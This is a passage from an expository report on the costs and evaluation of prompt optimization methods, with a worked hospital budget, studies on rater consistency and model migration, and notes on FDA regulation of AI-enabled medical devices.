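Ratings also vary when nobody has changed the output. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers weren't told that one idea, written by a person, appeared in both rounds. Agreement between a researcher's two ratings of it was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be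 confident that the change was more than noise. The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, however, didn't change significantly.

Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to tune a program that selected AI-written ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but ratings of the idea repeated unchanged in both rounds rose more, by 0.44 points. Relative to that idea, the tuned selection did 0.16 points worse, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The repeated idea's rise was not statistically significant either, so the researchers may not have become more generous in their ratings.

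### Tests that could separate the explanations

The simplest improvement to the clinical notes experiment would be to hide which prompt produced each note and to add physicians who had edited neither. The possible results point to different explanations:

| Result when nobody knows which prompt was used | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Other physicians also prefer the edited notes | The edits improved something the scores missed |
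| Only the editor prefers them | The edits suit one person's taste |
| The editor no longer has a preference | The editor had favored the notes for being their own |

A physician who has deleted every "None" will recognize notes without it, even in a blinded comparison. Knowing or guessing who wrote something can affect how people judge it, a bias that *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines in both human and AI raters of literary style. The other physicians' comparisons are therefore the more important part of the test. Ten physicians who each compare 20 pairs would also provide much better evidence about physicians in general than one who compares 200.

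The raters need clear questions as well. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers confused correctness with depth, and relevance with agreement. The confusion persisted in a second round, with the criteria rewritten as questions. An overall vote for the better note could hide the same problem. It would be better to ask separately whether a note is accurate, whether it is complete and whether it is pleasant to read. Including a few pairs twice, as Zhang and colleagues did with their repeated idea, would show how consistent each physician's answers are.

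Asking people to predict the filter's decisions can show whether they understand the prompt they have steered, which blind ratings can't. But in the Promptimizer experiment, the steered filters agreed with their owners' labels 64% of the time, so a participant could reach 64% accuracy without reading the prompt, just by predicting their own labels. The useful cases are those where the filter disagrees with its owner's labels, because someone who can predict those mistakes has learned something from the prompt.

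Before building *ValiAssist* (2026), its designers found that programming instructors hesitated to widely apply rules for checking AI-written feedback because they couldn't tell whether a rule would work beyond the case they had used to create it. The tool now shows which conditions of a rule each piece of feedback met, which explains a decision after it has been made. A prediction test would show whether instructors can also anticipate the next decision.

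The most direct test of control is to ask for a specific change and count how many answers the change fixes and how many it breaks. Participants in the Promptimizer experiment each pursued their own goals, so nobody could count how often they got what they asked for. Researchers could instead give everyone the same request, such as to stop flagging rude remarks about politicians' policies but keep flagging attacks on their ethnicity. One group would steer the search, while the other would have the same amount of time to relabel examples to match the request and rerun ProTeGi, since people can also express what they want through labels.

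## What the human and computing work costs

Steering a search takes experts' time, and the gains measured so far are small or uncertain. People who favor search alone point out that computing costs less than doctors' time. Defenders of plain prompts reply that a search still needs labelled examples, which doctors have to supply. Supporters of hybrid methods think an hour of a doctor's advice can replace many labels.

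### A formula and a hospital budget

The cost of a prompt over its life is roughly

$$C = w(\ell n + h r) + c m + k T$$

An hour of expert time costs $w$. Experts spend $\ell$ hours on each of $n$ labels, and $h$ hours on each of $r$ rounds of writing or review. The program makes $m$ model calls that cost $c$ each. The model or the task changes $k$ times, and testing and repairing the prompt costs $T$ each time.

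Suppose a hospital wants to find the 12% of its notes that mention a particular symptom. A clinician costs $120 an hour and labels a note in two minutes, so each label costs $4. A model call costs one cent, or $10 per 1,000 calls. This is a cautious figure, since the nine models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* cost between $0.04 and $9.16 per 1,000 calls, although clinical notes are longer than chess puzzles.

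Every method needs a test set of 500 notes, about 60 of them with the symptom. Refining the prompt by hand takes another 100 notes and four two-hour rounds. Both kinds of search use 300 development notes and 5,000 calls, and the hybrid method adds five one-hour reviews. After each model change, the hospital reruns the test for every method. It also repeats the search for the automated method, spends two more rounds on the prompt for the manual method, and does both for the hybrid.

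| | Plain prompt | Refined by hand | Search alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Development labels | $0 | $400 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Expert writing or review | $0 | $960 | $0 | $600 |
| Model calls | $5 | $9 | $55 | $55 |
| **First version** | **$2,005** | **$3,369** | **$3,255** | **$3,855** |
| Each model change | $5 | $487 | $55 | $295 |
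| **Total after three changes** | **$2,020** | **$4,830** | **$3,420** | **$4,740** |

The wage hardly affects how the methods rank on cost, because nearly all the money in every column pays for expert time. Search needs 200 more labels than handwriting but saves eight hours of writing, so it is cheaper at first only if each label takes less than about 2.3 minutes. At five minutes per label, the handwritten prompt would be about $1,100 cheaper.

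A rare symptom has the same effect. At 3% prevalence, the hospital must label four times as many notes to get the same number of positive cases. The first version then costs about $10,600 by hand and $12,900 with search alone. An engineer's time would also add to the cost of search. Eight hours of setup at $100 an hour would make writing the prompt by hand cheaper than search until the second model change.

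Five hours of review cost as much as 150 labels, which is half the development set. The hybrid method therefore can't beat search alone within this budget unless its reviews reduce the number of labels needed.

The plain prompt is always the cheapest option, so the other methods are worth their extra cost only if they produce better results. The first hybrid version costs $1,850 more than the plain prompt. If it raises sensitivity by five percentage points and the hospital screens 10,000 patients a year, it finds 60 more affected patients in the first year, at about $31 each. Few hospitals would refuse to pay that, but automated search alone might find the same 60 for less.

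### What the computing costs

Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments found that about half of searches did worse than a plain prompt, give rough prices:

| Step | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Test whether there is room to improve | $5 |
| Generate a batch of prompts and rank them | about $20 |
| Test whether two linked prompts affect each other | $80 |
| Optimize a whole system with DSPy | $1,000–5,000 |
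| Optimize a whole system with TextGrad | $5,000–10,000 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates for mid-tier models, and the largest are for systems with several prompts. A search for one prompt can cost far less. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* reports spending about $800 on 141 searches and 24 baseline tests, or less than $5 each on average, though the puzzles were short and most of the models were cheap.

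Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *CAPO* that EvoPrompt, the evolutionary method from 2023, needs 4 to 6 million input tokens for one task. At early-2025 prices, this cost about $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4. Their method, CAPO, also evolves prompts but is designed to waste fewer tests. It uses about 97% of its input tokens to test prompts and 3% to write them.

CAPO uses a technique called racing to run fewer tests. It splits the development set into blocks and runs all the remaining prompts on one block at a time. After each block, it drops any prompt for which there are enough clearly better ones to fill the next round. Racing avoided 44% of the tests on average and helped the search reach good prompts sooner. With a full budget of 5 million tokens, CAPO did slightly better without racing, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

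CAPO also subtracts a length penalty from each prompt's score, because the hospital pays for a long prompt each time it uses one. At $2 per million tokens, an extra 1,000 tokens in the prompt would cost $200 over 100,000 notes, several times the price of the search in the budget above.

CAPO beat three other search methods in 11 of 15 comparisons. On grade-school math with Llama-3.3-70B, it reached 73.7%, while EvoPrompt reached 50.9%. Much of this lead came from solved examples in the prompt, since CAPO scored 59.2% without them.

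The experiments measured token use but not human work. Each task used 500 labelled examples for the search and another 500 for testing. At $4 a label, the 500 for the search would cost a hospital $2,000. Cutting the cost of a $34 search by 44% would save about $15, less than the price of four labels.

### The $5 test

Before paying for a search, a team can check whether better prompts are easy to find. The test that Zhang and colleagues propose takes about ten minutes:

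1. Have a language model write 10 to 20 candidate prompts.
2. Run the plain prompt and all the candidates on 20 questions that had no part in writing them.
3. Compare the best candidate with the plain prompt.
4. If it gains less than two points, keep the plain prompt. If it gains more, look for a format or structure that the model can produce but doesn't by default, then generate more prompts and rank them.

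In the paper's data, the two-point cut-off separated the one task where search helped from the three where it didn't. But the cut-off was drawn from those same four tasks, so it still needs testing on new ones. On Amazon's Nova Lite, the best method beat the plain prompt by 2.1 points on HelpSteer2, which would just pass the cut-off, while the other five methods scored below the plain prompt.

The test is also much too small for yes-or-no tasks such as symptom detection. With 20 notes, each answer is worth five points, so one lucky answer is enough to pass. The best of 15 equally good prompts would appear to gain about 12 points by luck alone, according to Giummarra and colleagues' formula and the spread they measured on math problems. Reducing that to two points would take about 720 notes, or $2,900 of labelling. It would be cheaper to pick the best candidate on a small set and then compare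 it with the plain prompt on fresh notes.

A failed test also doesn't rule out an improvement from hybrid methods, because a language model writes all the candidate prompts and the improvement may depend on what experts know. For example, 20 generated prompts might all fail to explain that "N+" means nausea in Dutch emergency notes.

### What experts' hours have bought

Srinivasan and Menzies, who had experts review rules for tuning software, kept unusually good records of the effort. Nine unpaid experts took part, and a tenth withdrew. The nine had 81 email exchanges in total, with 6 to 10 per expert over 5 to 17 days. The first reply was at most 19 lines long, and later ones were one to three lines.

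The records don't show how long the experts spent on their replies. If the first reply took half an hour and each later one took five minutes, an expert with ten exchanges would spend 75 minutes, which would cost $150 at the hospital's rate. In the hospital budget, a review that short would lower the cost of the first hybrid version to about $3,400. That version would then have to save only 38 labels to match the cost of search alone.

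The emails led to a modest improvement. The study scored each result by its largest shortfall from the ideal, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). On a simulation of flight software, the median was 0.114 with the experts' rules and 0.123 with EZR, a simple search program that uses no experts. On a task about planning software requirements, the scores were 0.124 and 0.155. The two methods tied in the study's main statistical ranking. EZR cost nothing and took 0.04 seconds.

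A language model that checked its own proposals against its own rules cost about half a cent per run. It was in the best statistical group on five of the eight expert tasks, compared with seven for the experts' rules. Its typical results were often as good as those from the experts' rules, but it had occasional bad runs that the experts' rules seem to have prevented. For a hospital, avoiding rare bad results could matter more than a small change in the median. The experts' rules can also be reused in later searches, which spreads their cost.

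Expert time has sometimes been poor value. At the hospital's hourly rate, the 70 hours the delivery company spent refining rules would cost $8,400, far more than the cost of the automated version, which was just as accurate.

### Using less expert time

Hybrid methods can save experts' time by sending them mainly the cases where the model's answers are uncertain, as GradeHITL and Promptimizer do. Suppose the hospital runs its prompt five times on each of the 300 development notes, for $15, and the answers differ on 60. A clinician labels those 60 and a random 40 of the other 240, which takes 100 labels instead of 300 and saves $800.

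To estimate accuracy on all 300 notes, the program must count each of the 40 random notes six times, since each represents six. Otherwise the score mostly describes difficult cases. Using fewer notes also reduces safety, because errors can go unnoticed. If the model consistently misses five of the 240 notes that the random sample represents, there is about a 40% chance that the sample contains none of them.

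Grouping similar errors shortens each review. If a round leaves 30 errors and each takes two minutes to read, the review lasts an hour. If the errors fall into six groups that take five minutes each, it lasts half an hour. This works only if the program groups them correctly, so the clinician should open a few cases from each group.

The simplest way to reduce the work is to stop early, since later rounds added little in the experiments with ProTeGi and Pythia. Srinivasan and Menzies capped the work in advance at ten rules to review and ten exchanges per expert.

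With 100 development labels and three half-hour reviews, the first hybrid version would cost about $2,650, well below the $3,855 in the original budget. Search alone could use the same 100 labels and would cost about $2,470, so smarter labelling doesn't give hybrid methods an advantage over search. The reviews are worth the extra $180 only if they make the prompts better or more legible. A development set of 100 notes also makes overfitting more likely for both methods.

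### When the model changes

Providers regularly withdraw old models, so even a prompt that works well needs retesting. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes this at Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has to replace a model about every 12 months in every product that uses it.

To compare possible replacements, three people graded 146 answers together, and the company used these grades to measure the errors of a model judge. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and it accepts a share $q$ of a new model's answers, the new model's true accuracy is approximately

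$$\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

On the company's own questions, the judge accepted 90.5% of correct answers ($a = 0.905$) and 37.5% of wrong ones ($b = 0.375$). If it accepts 70% of a model's answers, about 61% of that model's answers are probably correct. Casey and colleagues use a fuller version of this correction that also allows for the small number of graded answers. The company can reuse the grades for later models, which keeps $T$ low, as long as the judge treats a new model's mistakes like the old one's. Even if the company corrected the average well, a judge that accepts more than a third of wrong answers would be far too lenient for medical advice.

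Most of the work in this move was testing rather than rewriting. With the old prompt, most of the replacement models answered more questions correctly than the retiring model had, though one needed examples of the output format. The researchers then tried five adapted prompts on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better on both sets of questions. The better of two prompts from MIPROv2 raised the score on the company's questions by about 8 points, partly because the model declined to answer more often, but lowered the score on a public set by half a point.

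*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that another company had more trouble. Moving an application from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 took significant effort, even with a set of test cases ready. The results improved after the prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

Larger tests of transfer between models give mixed results:

- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, moving a searched prompt to another model improved accuracy over the plain prompt in 31 of 49 pairs and lowered it in 16.
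- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with each model's baseline.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) moved shortened prompts with solved examples among six models. Most still worked, but one from Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five of the others.

A prompt that greatly improves one model may not improve another. In the chess experiment, the prompt with the largest gain on the model it was developed on, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. A prompt developed on Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, improved all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any search run on DeepSeek did. The researchers chose each prompt by its best single score on the same puzzles, so the gains on the original models are probably somewhat inflated.

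So it makes sense to test the old prompt on the new model before paying for a new search. For symptom detection, the test costs only $5 in the hospital budget, because the labels on the notes stay valid when the model changes. But a new model writes new letters to patients, and a doctor has to grade them again. If grading takes ten minutes for each of 100 letters, it costs $2,000 every time the model changes.

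If the old prompt fails, a new search may damage the parts that still work. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that edits based only on errors can quickly overwrite important instructions in an expert's prompt. Its method also gives the search program feedback on what the prompt does well, so that the program keeps those parts. A hospital could add a short expert review at this point, so that someone who knows why a line is there can stop the program from deleting it.

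### Official approval for medical software

Some medical software needs official approval, which can cost more than everything in the hospital budget. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. When a device on the market needs to change, the agency generally requires a further submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. At the hospital's rate, 100 hours of staff time on a submission would cost $12,000, more than twice any total in the table.

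A company can avoid a new FDA submission for each change by getting a plan approved in advance, as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains. According to the 2024 version, the plan describes the specific changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance is not legally binding, and companies can propose another approach that meets the law.

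Such a plan would probably suit a search with strict limits better than one that can rewrite any part of the prompt. For example, a company might propose letting the program edit only the list of findings to ignore, and requiring sensitivity to stay above 80% on a fixed set of notes. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept such a plan for a prompt. A clinician who edits the prompt by hand would face the same difficulty, because the regulator is concerned with the change to the device, regardless of who wrote it.

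Some software falls outside these requirements. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that a January 2026 document clarifies which tools that support doctors' decisions are not devices. The National Law Review gives the example of software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider. The FDA says it would not enforce device requirements on such software if the software meets the other criteria.

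It is less clear what a device maker must do when an outside provider updates the model its device uses. The FDA asked for views on this in August 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from internal records kept by the manufacturer to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Model developers might also be able to file confidential information about their models with the agency, but, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not change policy.
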